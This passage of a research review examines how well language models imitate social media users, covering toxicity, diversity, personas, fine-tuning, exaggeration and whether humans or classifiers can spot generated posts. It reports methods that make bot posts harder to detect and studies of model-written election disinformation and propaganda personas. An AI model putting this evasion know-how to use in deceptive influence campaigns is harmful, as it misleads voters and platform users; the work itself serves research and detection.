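Fine-tuning doesn't reliably teach models to write hateful posts. All five models were trained on the same set, which deliberately included 977 hateful examples, but only two learned to write such posts to any great extent. Using a bigger model didn't help either, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral changed far more than the 24-billion-parameter one.

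### Why the hostility goes missing

Like Ng and Carley, Buitrago López and colleagues suspect safety training. They also consider the prompt and the model's general training as an assistant plausible causes. Their prompt suggested emotions "such as enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt, or surprise" but did not list anger. Separating these causes would require giving the same prompts to the same model before and after its safety training, which none of these studies did.

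Outright refusal can't fully explain the missing hate. When a model in the Spanish study tended to avoid sensitive news, the researchers switched to a variant that refuses less, but the hate was still missing. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote abuse at roughly the rate found in real posts when a line in the prompt asked for it. Safety training therefore seems to change a model's default behavior more than what it can write, although swearing remained rare even on request.

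Models can also write hostile posts when researchers don't intend it. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a social network whose accounts are all run by language models, and found that toxic posts were spread across many moderately toxic accounts, much as they are among humans. Nudo (2025) had models reply to political posts in place of real users and found that giving the models more information about a user made the replies more coherent but also more extreme and toxic, to the point of caricature. Adding detail about users to liven up a simulation that is too mild may therefore make its posts more extreme or toxic than real ones.

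The lack of positive words in AuraSight's posts more likely comes from its prompts, or from how the software counted such words, than from safety training. Praising a singer is harmless, and what GPT-OSS wrote about the Spanish news was far too cheerful.

### What averages hide

Simulated comments can match the average toxicity of real ones without matching the range. Suppose nine people in a group of ten post mild comments with a toxicity score of 0.05, and the tenth posts a vicious one that scores 0.95. The average is 0.14. Ten simulated users who each score 0.14 have the same average, but none of them is as mild as the nine or as vicious as the tenth. A moderation system that removes everything above 0.6 would remove one of the real comments and none of the simulated ones.

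That threshold comes from a simulator described in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), in which some posts must be toxic enough to trigger moderation. Its designers therefore choose among prompts by comparing the whole distribution of toxicity scores for generated posts with that for real posts. The cosine scores in the *Next Reply* study are computed from averages, so they can't distinguish between sets of posts with the same average but different distributions.

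In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2026), Composta, Fontana and colleagues gave their agents profiles and opinions drawn from real online conversations. The agents wrote coherent posts and formed a realistic network, but their posts varied less in tone and toxicity than the real ones. Changing the simulation's settings made no significant difference, and Composta and colleagues conclude that the agents need more careful cognitive modelling at the start.

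Fine-tuning can make generated replies match real ones more closely on average while making them much less varied. In the Spanish study, it brought GPT-OSS's mix of positive, neutral and negative replies about five times closer to the real mix. But the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 81% to 19% because the model had started to repeat the same phrases, a problem that checking sentiment alone would have missed.

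Similarity scores for single posts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a user posts about football, her dog and the parking on her street. If a model writes ten posts in her name, all about football, each may closely resemble one of her real posts. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tests for this by finding the real post closest to each generated one and counting how many different real posts are matched. In this example, none of her posts about the dog or the parking would be matched.

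A persona may make the problem worse. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) found that posts by the same AI-run account on Chirper were more alike than posts by the same account in either comparison group. The study linked this to the accounts repeating keywords from their descriptions. For example, an account described as a retired piano teacher might keep mentioning the piano.

More varied posts aren't always more realistic, though. Posts on Moltbook, another network for AI agents, had a more varied vocabulary than posts on Reddit, but *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports a classifier that told the two apart with an F1 of 0.88. The prompted replies in the *Next Reply* study also covered more topics than the real ones. People on social media can be quite repetitive, and a good imitation has to be repetitive in the same ways.

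### A larger model from 2026

Most of these results come from small models, and no published comparison seems to include the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The closest is *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026), which tests two Google flagship models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Wen and colleagues collected 2,194 Reddit posts from 2020 that linked to COVID-19 news, along with 9,947 of the most upvoted comments on them, from 207 communities. Each model wrote one comment per post. It worked first from the article alone, then with the community's name added, and finally with the community's description and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real or generated, with words such as "frustrated" or "sarcastic". In a manual check, people accepted 96.6% of its labels.

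Naming the community helped Gemini 3.1 Pro a great deal with overall profiles, such as which communities are gloomier than others, but much less with individual news stories. The model's comment matched the community's positive, negative or neutral attitude 63% of the time, up from 59% without the name. Wen and colleagues describe the gains as largely collapsing at this level, which is a little harsh, because even the most upvoted real comment matched only 68% of the time, while random tones matched 40%. Their description fits better on a stricter measure, which ranked the posts by how positive the reaction was. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.34 with the real one, compared with 0.57 for the top comment.

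With the name, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone of real comments more often in 95 communities but less often in 75.

Unlike GPT-OSS, both Gemini models were too negative about news that real users had not taken badly. They were also too sarcastic. Given only the article, they wrote sarcastic comments 35% to 37% of the time, compared with 22% for real users. Step-by-step reasoning brought the figure down to almost exactly 22%. Although Gemini 2.5 Pro was then sarcastic about as often as Reddit users, it was not sarcastic about the same things, and its comments matched the tone of a real comment on the same post less often than before, 31% of the time instead of 36%.

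The models' range of tones remained narrow. Across all the posts, they used between 112 and 139 different tones, depending on the prompt. The most upvoted real comments, counted one per post for a fair comparison, had 206. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer model, used fewer tones than Gemini 2.5 Pro with each of the three prompts.

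## Experiments with richer prompts, examples and fine-tuning

Generated posts may differ from real ones partly because the model has little information about the people it imitates. If so, a fuller description, some of a person's old posts or extra training might make the posts more realistic. Several studies test this by varying what the model receives while keeping the task the same.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum, each time in place of a particular user. Eight of the models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the ninth is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers used 20 replies from each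 of 250 X users, 492 Reddit users and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts, treating each cluster as one user.

The researchers measured detectability and semantic similarity. Detectability is how often a trained classifier correctly sorts replies into generated and real. Half the replies are of each kind, so guessing would score 50%. Semantic similarity is how close a generated reply is in meaning to the person's real one. To measure it, the researchers used a program to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, as in the *Next Reply* study. Here, unrelated texts score near 0.

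A generated reply can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose someone complains that the 8.15 train has failed to turn up again, and the real reply is "should have cycled". A generated "lol classic" would pass as human but doesn't mention cycling, while "It may be worth considering a bicycle" has the right meaning but sounds like a machine.

Pagan and colleagues began with a common method, a prompt containing a persona, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies. The classifier was still right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Median similarity ranged from about 0.2 on X to about 0.35 on Bluesky.

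### Adding one ingredient at a time

To see which information matters, the researchers started with a bare request for a short reply and added four ingredients in order.

| Ingredient added | What it consists of | Change in detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A description of the user's interests, style and usual topics | Roughly none, or slightly up |
| Examples | Ten of the user's past replies | Down 2 to 6 points |
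| Retrieved context | Material from the user's earlier posts that resembles the current message | Down 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the study's training data | Down for some models, up for others |

The persona's failure is a problem for the many simulations that rely on one. A description such as "writes short, sarcastic comments about taxes" doesn't specify what the person's sarcasm looks like, but ten real replies would show it much more fully.

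The best combination for each model usually lowered detection accuracy by about 10 points, and sometimes by 15 to 20. The replies hardest to detect mostly came from base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Even these replies were still detected 75% to 85% of the time. Fine-tuning helped the assistant models most but made some base models easier to detect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

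When models were given only a persona, many of their replies on X could be recognised by their hashtags and emojis. After the improvements, average word length was the best clue on all three platforms, and toxicity remained a strong one on X and Reddit. Some differences in emotional vocabulary also remained, though far fewer than before. Correcting the hashtags may therefore make a simulation look right at a glance while leaving it easy for software to recognise.

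### The best of 20 replies

Pagan and colleagues next had each model write 20 replies to every message and kept one. In one version, a separate classifier, trained on features such as word length, punctuation and toxicity, picked the reply most likely to pass as human. In the other, they kept the reply closest in meaning to the real one.

Choosing the most human-looking reply typically lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, to between 70% and 80% overall. The median similarities show that it did not improve similarity in meaning.

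| | Persona prompt, no selection | Most human-looking of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The paper concludes that making replies sound human conflicts with making them say what the real person said. In its prompt experiments, the combinations that were hardest to detect also produced replies further in meaning from the real ones. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. This may be because real replies are hard to predict. A bland reply that restates the subject of a post is never very far in meaning from the real one, but a humanlike joke will usually differ from the one the person made.

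The selection experiment is weaker evidence that the two goals compete. If they did, the two methods would hardly ever choose the same reply. The methods agreed 5% to 10% of the time, and two random choices from 20 replies would agree 5% of the time. Choosing by meaning also left the replies about as detectable as before, or slightly less so. The goals therefore look more unrelated than opposed.

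In practice, a simulator can't choose the replies closest in meaning to the real ones, because it doesn't have the real ones. A researcher can screen for human-sounding replies in any scenario. How much the loss of meaning matters depends on the simulation's purpose. It matters less for an invented person such as Tamsin, the piano teacher, who has no real reply to match. But if the simulation is meant to predict how 250 actual people would respond to a rumour, a convincing reply with the wrong content is an error that a reader is unlikely to notice.

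### Biographies and posting histories

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* separates the effect of describing a user from that of showing the model what the user wrote. In its main task, conditioned comment prediction, a model writes a real user's latest reply to a post. The model receives a biography, up to 29 of the user's earlier exchanges, both or neither. A much larger model writes the biography from the same exchanges, so the two inputs cover the same behaviour.

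The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 650 English-speaking X users, first with prompting alone and then after fine-tuning on 3,800 other users. Distance in meaning is one minus the cosine similarity, so lower is better.

| What the model received | Length relative to real reply, prompted → fine-tuned | Distance in meaning, prompted → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 4.42 → 1.00 | 0.615 → 0.418 |
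| Post and biography | 4.91 → 0.94 | 0.513 → 0.407 |
| Post and history | 1.12 → 1.09 | 0.428 → 0.399 |
| Post, biography and history | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.420 → 0.397 |

The biography brought the prompted replies closer in meaning to real ones, but they were almost five times too long. The history improved both. About five past exchanges were enough to correct the length, but the fine-tuned model's word overlap with real replies was still rising near the limit of 29 exchanges. Once the model had the history, the biography added very little.

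The fine-tuned model did about as well with no information about the user (0.418) as the prompted model did with all of it (0.420). Much of the apparent success at imitating a particular person may therefore come from imitating how people generally write on X. This is encouraging for invented scenarios like AuraSight, where the characters have no posting histories. For such cases, the paper suggests showing the model some generic exchanges by other people, which should at least get the format right, but it didn't test this.

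In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues also found that giving models past conversations makes their messages more realistic. They had two models imitate Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, always with a persona and sometimes with the five past threads most similar to the current one. Adding the threads lowered their best detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random generated message as more suspicious than a random real one, from 0.986 to 0.953. The AUC of a simpler detector based on linguistic features fell further, from 0.901 to 0.817. The rate of links in generated messages rose from 0.3% to 0.9%, compared with 4.2% in real messages.

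In that study, messages from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model were slightly harder to detect than those from an 8-billion-parameter Gemma model, which seems to contradict Pagan and colleagues' finding that size doesn't help. But the comparison of two Llama models is better evidence about the effect of size, because Qwen and Gemma come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

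Examples probably help less with social media than with more formal writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of ordinary people's writing and found that the models could partly imitate the style of news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forums.

### Why fine-tuning helps in some studies and not in others

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, got a far larger benefit from fine-tuning than Pagan and colleagues did. They asked four OpenAI and Meta models for tweets that took a given stance on one of eleven divisive topics, such as Brexit or abortion. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's tweets could tell them from real ones with 99.9% accuracy. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 tweets about random topics, a classifier trained on the new output was only 71.6% accurate. With just 800 tweets for fine-tuning, the accuracy was 72.3%.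 Fine-tuning took between 10 minutes and 3 hours per model and cost at most $26.

The studies disagree partly because they compare fine-tuning with different baselines. Dawkins and colleagues started from a prompt that contained only a topic and a stance, so all the improvements were left to fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, after examples and retrieved context had already made the easier corrections. The comment prediction results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning reduced the distance in meaning by 0.197 when the model had only the post, but by 0.023 when it also had a biography and a history. Dawkins and colleagues also found that an example helps even without fine-tuning. When GPT-4o received a real tweet and wrote ten variations on it, detection accuracy was 86.7%.

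The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the type of model. Dawkins and colleagues' four models were all assistants, so they had habits that fine-tuning could remove. GPT-4o, for example, used far more emojis than people do and wrote longer tweets, and fine-tuning almost eliminated both differences. It also used too many hashtags before fine-tuning and too few afterwards. Base models have less of an assistant's manner to begin with, which may be why fine-tuning sometimes made them worse in Pagan and colleagues' experiments.

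The tasks also differ, since a tweet against Brexit only has to read like a tweet, while a reply has to respond to something, and in a simulation of real users it should respond as a particular person would. Training on other people's posts suits the first task better than the second. In one example from *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, a user had replied "Story of my life" to a sarcastic post about a meeting that could have been an email. Llama's prompted reply was "That is annoying", and its fine-tuned reply was "You should be grateful you have a job." The fine-tuned reply resembles what people write on X, but it disagrees with the user's.

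This problem affected the averages in languages the model handles less well. Fine-tuning Llama on German posts increased the word overlap with real replies but barely reduced the distance in meaning, from 0.509 to 0.504. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made the length of the replies more realistic but increased the distance in meaning, from 0.579 to 0.605. The Luxembourgish comments came from a moderated news site, so the language may not be the only cause.

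Finally, fine-tuning has little room to improve scores on measures where the original model already does well. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, fine-tuned two small assistant models on posts and dialogues labelled by personality. Three language models used as judges rated them no better at playing different personalities than the originals. Assistant models are already good at following an instruction to be, say, anxious and talkative, but their output lacks the texture of real posts, which a personality score doesn't measure. Similarity scores can also miss differences that a classifier detects, as Münker and colleagues found with their fine-tuned replies.

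### When more information produces a caricature

Giving a model a user's posting history can make it exaggerate that user's traits. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models, a small and a large one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, reply to tweets about the 2024 US presidential election in place of 1,186 real X users. In one condition, the model received only a score for the user's political leaning, from -1 for left to 1 for right. In the other, it received the user's name, biography and 30 tweets, but no score. A classifier then labelled each reply as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or, if it didn't explicitly support either side, neutral.

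When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican with the score alone and 95% with the history. For users classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

The way the study classifies users suggests how this could happen. It averages the labels of 50 tweets, counting pro-Republican ones as 1, pro-Democrat ones as -1 and neutral ones as 0, and classifies anyone between -0.25 and 0.25 as neutral. Someone with 12 pro-Trump tweets and 38 neutral ones averages 0.24 and is therefore classified as neutral. A sample of 30 of those tweets would contain about seven in favour of Trump. If the model's output reflects only those seven, the simulated user will support Trump constantly, although the real one did so only occasionally.

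The 95% is a bad sign for the same reason. Nudo and colleagues score each reply by how well it matches the user's political side. For a Republican, a pro-Republican reply gets 1, a neutral one 0.5 and a pro-Democrat one 0, so a Republican whose replies are half pro-Republican and half neutral averages 0.75. When given users' histories, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were more consistent than the people they were imitating, who sometimes just joke or ask a question.

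Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration", meaning that the model amplifies a person's most noticeable traits. The models also overused symbols that mark someone's political side. About 13% of the real tweets contained emojis and 4% contained hashtags, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA were up to 10 to 15 times as common. The researchers report that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, although the difference in hashtag counts was slight.

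The toxicity results are more mixed. About 5% of the real replies were toxic, meaning that an automated classifier scored them above 0.6 out of 1. When prompts included only a user's political score, every model produced few toxic replies. When prompts included the user's tweet history, toxicity rose, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. The researchers also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. Replies as toxic as the user's usual tweets would rank near the middle on average. Most models' replies ranked higher, and those from Google's models often ranked above all 30 tweets. A high-ranking reply can still be harmless, though. For example, if a user's tweets score between 0.01 and 0.20, a reply that scores 0.21 outranks them all.

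The paper attributes exaggeration to training, theorizing that models give extra weight to slogans and labels because these are good predictors of the surrounding text. It considers the prompts an unlikely cause. But it used only one prompt with histories, and that prompt tells the model that the biography reflects the user's ideology and values and should guide its tone. This instruction could lead the model to put the user's politics into every reply. Measuring its effect would require running the same histories through a plainer prompt.

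Tests of simulated users also have to distinguish successful individuality from exaggeration. *Shachi* (2025) re-runs CoMPosT, a 2023 test that scores the two separately. The individuality score measures whether a persona's answers differ from those of a default persona, and the exaggeration score measures how much they overstate what the persona would typically bring to the topic. A good simulated user should score high on individuality and low on exaggeration.

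### Agreement comes more easily than dissent

GPT-4 erred in a different direction in a study of Reddit during the 2016 US election. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) took threads from two forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. They removed the last comment of each thread and had GPT-4 Turbo write a replacement. The prompt included either the real user's comments from 2015, an invented comment praising the forum's candidate, an invented comment attacking that candidate, or no comment history.

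The invented supporters backed the candidate in more than half of their comments, while the invented opponents attacked the candidate in fewer than 30% of theirs. With real histories, almost no generated comments opposed the candidate, even though 22% of the histories in the Trump forum and 11% in the Clinton forum were hostile to the candidate. Fewer than about 1% of generated comments were violent in any condition.

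Some of the invented comments were a poor fit for 2016. The supportive one about Trump called for him to come "back", and the hostile one criticized his time in office, which hadn't started yet. These mistakes could have distorted the model's output, but the attack on Clinton contained none and didn't produce much dissent either.

Cirulli and colleagues, like Barolo, suspect that assistant training is the cause, and they add that disagreeing is harder because it requires a contrary opinion. The setting probably contributes too, because most of the threads opened with a post in favour of the candidate, and a model that goes along with the conversation will sound like a supporter. This may also explain why the results differ from those of Nudo and colleagues, since the models could have been agreeing with a forum that favoured the candidate here and following a user's partisan history there.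 But the two studies used different models, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers couldn't easily tell the generated comments from real ones by reading them, but a simple classifier could tell the users apart. To train it, they converted every comment to numbers that represent its meaning and averaged the numbers for each user. The classifier had to separate real users from the four kinds of generated ones, and it identified the real users with an F1 of 0.99 in both forums. Classifying users this way is easier than classifying single comments, because small differences that recur in every comment add up. The generated users given an invented history also resembled each other more than those given real histories did, as one would expect when they all share one comment.

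### Personas that combine ideology, style and tone

A researcher simulating operator accounts may want personas that stay on message in any conversation. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested eight personas. Each combined an ideology (from far left to far right), a communication style such as aggressive or empathetic, a tone such as sarcastic or motivational, and a stance instruction such as "disagree" or "curious". Olejnik had four models play every persona in 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. All four models were small enough to run on consumer hardware, and one is built into Google's Chrome browser.

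The models wrote 11,520 replies and never refused, even when playing far-right or far-left characters. An LLM judge scored how well each reply matched the persona's style, tone and politics. The typical score was a little over 4 out of 5 for every model. The choice of model explained no more than about 5% of the variation in scores. Olejnik concludes that the persona matters more than the model. That is plausible for these four models, but all of them are fairly small, and the personas were designed to be as different as possible.

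The model replied to the original post in half the runs and to the comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other half. The far-left and far-right personas were much more extreme when replying to the comment. The judge found 69% to 85% of those replies both forceful and explicitly ideological, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 64% of replies to the original post. Olejnik attributes this to having to answer a counter-argument. But the comment argues against the post, and the persona may also disagree with the post, so some of these replies were probably to a comment on the persona's own side.

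Average ideological adherence also rose, from between 3.39 and 3.75 to between 3.88 and 4.05, on a scale with a maximum of 4.6. But how forcefully a reply expresses its politics makes up 30% of that score, so part of the apparent gain may reflect more forceful replies rather than closer adherence to the ideology.

Tone made a large difference to how extreme a persona seemed. When replying to the persuasive comment, the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona produced extreme replies 94% to 97% of the time, compared with 37% to 67% for the empathetic, analytical one. The two personas also had different stance instructions, so tone and style may not account for the whole gap.

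Olejnik also reports that sarcastic and condescending personas do worse with more context. In this comparison, only the judge received more context. It rated the same replies as less convincing when it was also shown the posts they answered, so the result doesn't show that the model wrote worse sarcasm. Only some of these personas scored lower. The empathetic, sarcastic right-winger and the formal, condescending moderate each lost about half a point, while the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona hardly changed and the aggressive, condescending far-left one gained slightly. The difficulty may lie in combining sarcasm with empathy.

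The judge was Qwen3-30B, which was also one of the four models writing the replies, and no people checked its scores. More importantly, the study did not compare the replies with those of real partisans. A high score means the model followed its instructions, and Nudo and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do this so thoroughly that it no longer resembles a person. Olejnik considers the personas excessively consistent and proposes using this consistency to detect them.

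### What exaggeration would do to a simulated campaign

Suppose a researcher builds an audience from the histories of real voters to test whether fifty operator accounts can win over the undecided. If the model makes most of the neutral users partisan, few will be left to win over. The campaign will seem to fail, and the researcher may conclude that voters resist propaganda.

If a model exaggerates its replies, a simulated campaign meant to inflame an argument could seem far more effective than a real one would be. Other agents see each exaggerated reply in their feeds, and if they answer it more forcefully than an ordinary post, the conversation escalates without much help from the operators. If the model is too agreeable, operators sent to disrupt a friendly forum would keep agreeing with its members, and the forum would look harder to disrupt than it is.

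Exaggeration would also distort tests of coordination detectors. Unconnected Republican users who all overuse #MAGA would look coordinated, much as AuraSight's accounts do when they draw their hashtags from a shared pool.

A researcher can check for these problems by first running the simulation without any operators and comparing the shares of neutral, toxic and hashtagged replies with those of the real users. Checking only one of these measures can mislead, because a model that is realistic in one respect may be unrealistic in another. In Nudo and colleagues' tests with posting histories, the larger Gemini model came closest to the users' real political output, but Google's models were also the ones that exceeded the human rate of toxicity. The smaller Mistral model had the most realistic variety of words.

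## Whether human readers can tell

Software can find many differences between generated and real posts, but people scrolling through a feed have only their own judgement. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested that judgement by showing people a real Reddit thread beside a generated one and asking which was real.

The real threads came from December 2023, late enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They covered everyday subjects such as feta cheese, Windows 12 and whether to take your shoes off in a theatre. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B then wrote a replacement for every comment, given the original post, the comments generated so far and the length of the real comment. Each generated thread therefore had the same reply structure, usernames and profile pictures as the real one, and roughly the same number of words.

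The prompt described the model as a Reddit user who wanted to express opinions. It included instructions to make some typos, often leave off the final full stop and avoid explicitly agreeing with others. It contained no personas or example comments. Bouleimen and colleagues call this strategy minimal, although it corrects several habits of assistant models.

In May 2025, 203 people who had passed the attention checks made 1,205 judgements between a human thread and one written by a language model. They picked the human thread 61% of the time overall, 66% when the other thread was by GPT-4o and 56% when it was by Llama.

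One thread in each pair was real, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If a reader recognises the real thread in some pairs and guesses in the rest, she has to recognise it in 22% of pairs to be right 61% of the time, because she will guess correctly in half of the others. By the same reasoning, readers recognised the real thread in 32% of the GPT-4o pairs and 12% of the Llama pairs.

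Bouleimen and colleagues instead emphasise that readers were wrong 39% of the time, which exceeds the 30% "traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test". The 30% comes from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that, in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The comparison is weak because Turing's questioner could ask anything, while these readers could only read. Also, in a choice between two threads, a 30% error rate would mean that readers recognised the real one in 40% of pairs and guessed in the rest, so it would not indicate a close imitation.

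Readers' accuracy didn't rise steadily with thread length, even though longer threads gave them more chances to spot a model. In the study's regression, readers facing Llama were right about 49% of the time with one comment, 66% with eight and 55% with sixteen. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that people may lose focus in long threads.

### What readers say gave it away

After the test, participants explained how they had decided. The researchers analysed the explanations of the 58 people who were right at least 80% of the time. About 83% of these explanations mentioned style, 49% content and 18% format.

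The most common specific complaint, in 49% of answers, was probably that the generated comments were too formal or polished. (The results section gives this figure for tone, but the table gives it for formality, which fits the rest of the paper better.) A lack of typos and slang came next, at 21%, followed by too much agreement, at 19%, although the prompt asked for typos and prohibited explicit agreement. Some people also thought the generated comments were longer, although the researchers had matched the word counts. The researchers suspect that the generated comments contained less information in the same number of words.

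These 58 people may not have been especially skilled. Each participant judged about six pairs, so reaching 80% meant getting at least five right. If all 203 participants had the same 61% chance of judging each pair correctly, about 51 of them would have done that well by luck. The explanations the 58 gave are therefore best treated as accounts of what ordinary readers notice, or think they notice.

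The experiment also made the task easier for the models in two ways. It copied the reply structure and comment lengths from real threads, whereas a simulation has to generate them. And it avoided sensitive topics, so readers had less chance to notice the lack of hostility in generated posts. They might identify generated posts more often in a thread about immigration, for example.

### Earlier tests and their human baselines

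Readers had done about as badly in 2022, with a much weaker model. *Social Simulacra*, the imitation of Reddit described earlier, used GPT-3 to write threads for 50 forums that were created after the model's release. Participants looked through each real forum, then saw a real thread and a generated one, and picked the real one 59% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when the prompt left out the personas, and 79% of the time when it left out the description of the forum. Personas therefore made the generated threads harder for people to spot, although Pagan and colleagues found that they did not help to fool a classifier.

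*Social Simulacra* compared real Reddit threads with threads by GPT-3 and by paid crowdworkers, although Bouleimen and colleagues write that it compared GPT-3's threads only with the crowdworkers'. Participants spotted the crowdworkers' threads 68% of the time, more often than they spotted GPT-3's. The crowdworkers were human but didn't sound like regulars on the forum. Readers in such tests seem to judge whether a text belongs where they found it, which depends only partly on whether a human wrote it.

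Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, had 13 models write the kinds of text a real campaign might need: news articles, account biographies, posts and replies. Some accused a British MP of misusing campaign funds, and others announced a false date for local elections. Each of the 2,340 participants saw 60 items by one model and 60 by people, and labelled each item as human or AI. They labelled items by Llama 3 70B as human 62% of the time and items by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as human 59% of the time.

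Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%, which Williams and colleagues take to mean that people couldn't tell their output from human writing. That doesn't follow, because readers who call 60% of a model's texts human and 95% of real people's texts human can tell the two apart fairly well. The scores of the human-written items are a better standard, and on average Llama 3 and Gemini scored higher than those items, although not for the false election date. But another team of researchers wrote those items, and they may have been no better at imitating angry voters than the crowdworkers were at imitating Reddit users. The result is good evidence that a campaign could replace hired writers with a model, but weaker evidence that the model's posts resemble real ones.

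In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) let people talk to the bots. They created 30 accounts on Mastodon, a platform similar to X, by giving ten personas to each of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Thirty-six people joined the discussions without knowing how many bots there were, and they correctly identified other users as human or bot only 42% of the time. The choice of persona affected their judgement much more than the choice of model did.

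A follow-up by Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, found the same 42% accuracy among 1,095 people who only read the threads. They probably scored below the 50% expected from random guessing mainly because they underestimated how many replies came from bots. The low score doesn't show that the bots seemed more human than the humans. Bots had written 85% of the replies in the full dataset, so someone who called every reply human would have been right only 15% of the time. The survey used only the first five replies in each thread, though, and their mix may have been different. The people who wrote the human replies had also received personas worded like the bots' prompts, so the readers were comparing two kinds of role-play.

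### Results from 2026

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) also found that readers tend to assume a person wrote what they are reading. When readers didn't answer "don't know", they were right 56.5% of the time. They recognised 75% of human-written posts but only 50% of those a model had altered.

The overall figure makes readers look slightly worse than they were, because about three-quarters of the verdicts were on altered posts. With equal numbers of each kind, the same rates would give an overall figure of 63%. Readers were more likely to recognise posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 than those altered by Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model, so posts altered by a more capable model aren't necessarily harder to spot.

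Training a model specifically to pass as human can help more than using a larger one. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on real users' replies, then trained it further by trial and error. The model wrote four replies to each message, and a much larger model compared each one with the user's real reply and scored how convincingly it could pass as that user's. The training made high-scoring replies more likely.

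The researchers then recruited 360 people for tests on Reddit replies and chatbot conversations. Each person read a user's past messages and chose which of two replies that user had written. On Reddit, people chose the generated reply 41% of the time when the model had only ordinary fine-tuning and 50% of the time, the same as chance, when it had the extra training. A version trained to match the content of real replies did about as well, at 52%.

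Claude Sonnet 4.6, not people, judged the replies by larger models. It rated GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as not much more human-like than the original 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers found that both larger models tended to write long, heavily hedged replies that sounded like an assistant.

People also couldn't reliably distinguish human-written news articles from those written by any of six models in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people.

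### Why classifiers succeed where readers fail

In Pagan and colleagues' experiments, classifiers were still right 70% to 80% of the time on replies selected for sounding human. A classifier has an advantage over a human reader because it learns from thousands of labelled examples, while a reader usually sees a few posts and never finds out which guesses were right.

Suppose a habit, such as starting with "honestly", appears in 30% of generated posts and 20% of real ones. With equal numbers of each, a reader who relies on this habit alone would be right 55% of the time. A classifier that combines ten unrelated habits of the same strength would be right about 65% of the time, and one that combines a hundred would be right about 88% of the time. These can include habits no reader would think to check, such as average word length. Münker and colleagues likewise note that each generated reply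 can look plausible even though a large collection shows consistent patterns.

But people also miss visible clues. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated Reddit threads with real ones on twelve measures, including repetition, politeness, disagreement and the depth of replies. A simulator passed a measure if two statistical tests showed no significant difference. Two samples of real threads, compared with each other, passed about 94% of the time. The platform simulator OASIS, running on GPT-5.4-mini, passed at most one measure in each of eight subject areas.

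Its faults were easy to see. None of its comments replied to another comment, whereas 46% of real comments did, and 35% opened with agreement, compared with 6% of real ones. In a thread about whether monitors are better than televisions for gaming, all 14 comments mentioned a desk and three began with the same sentence.

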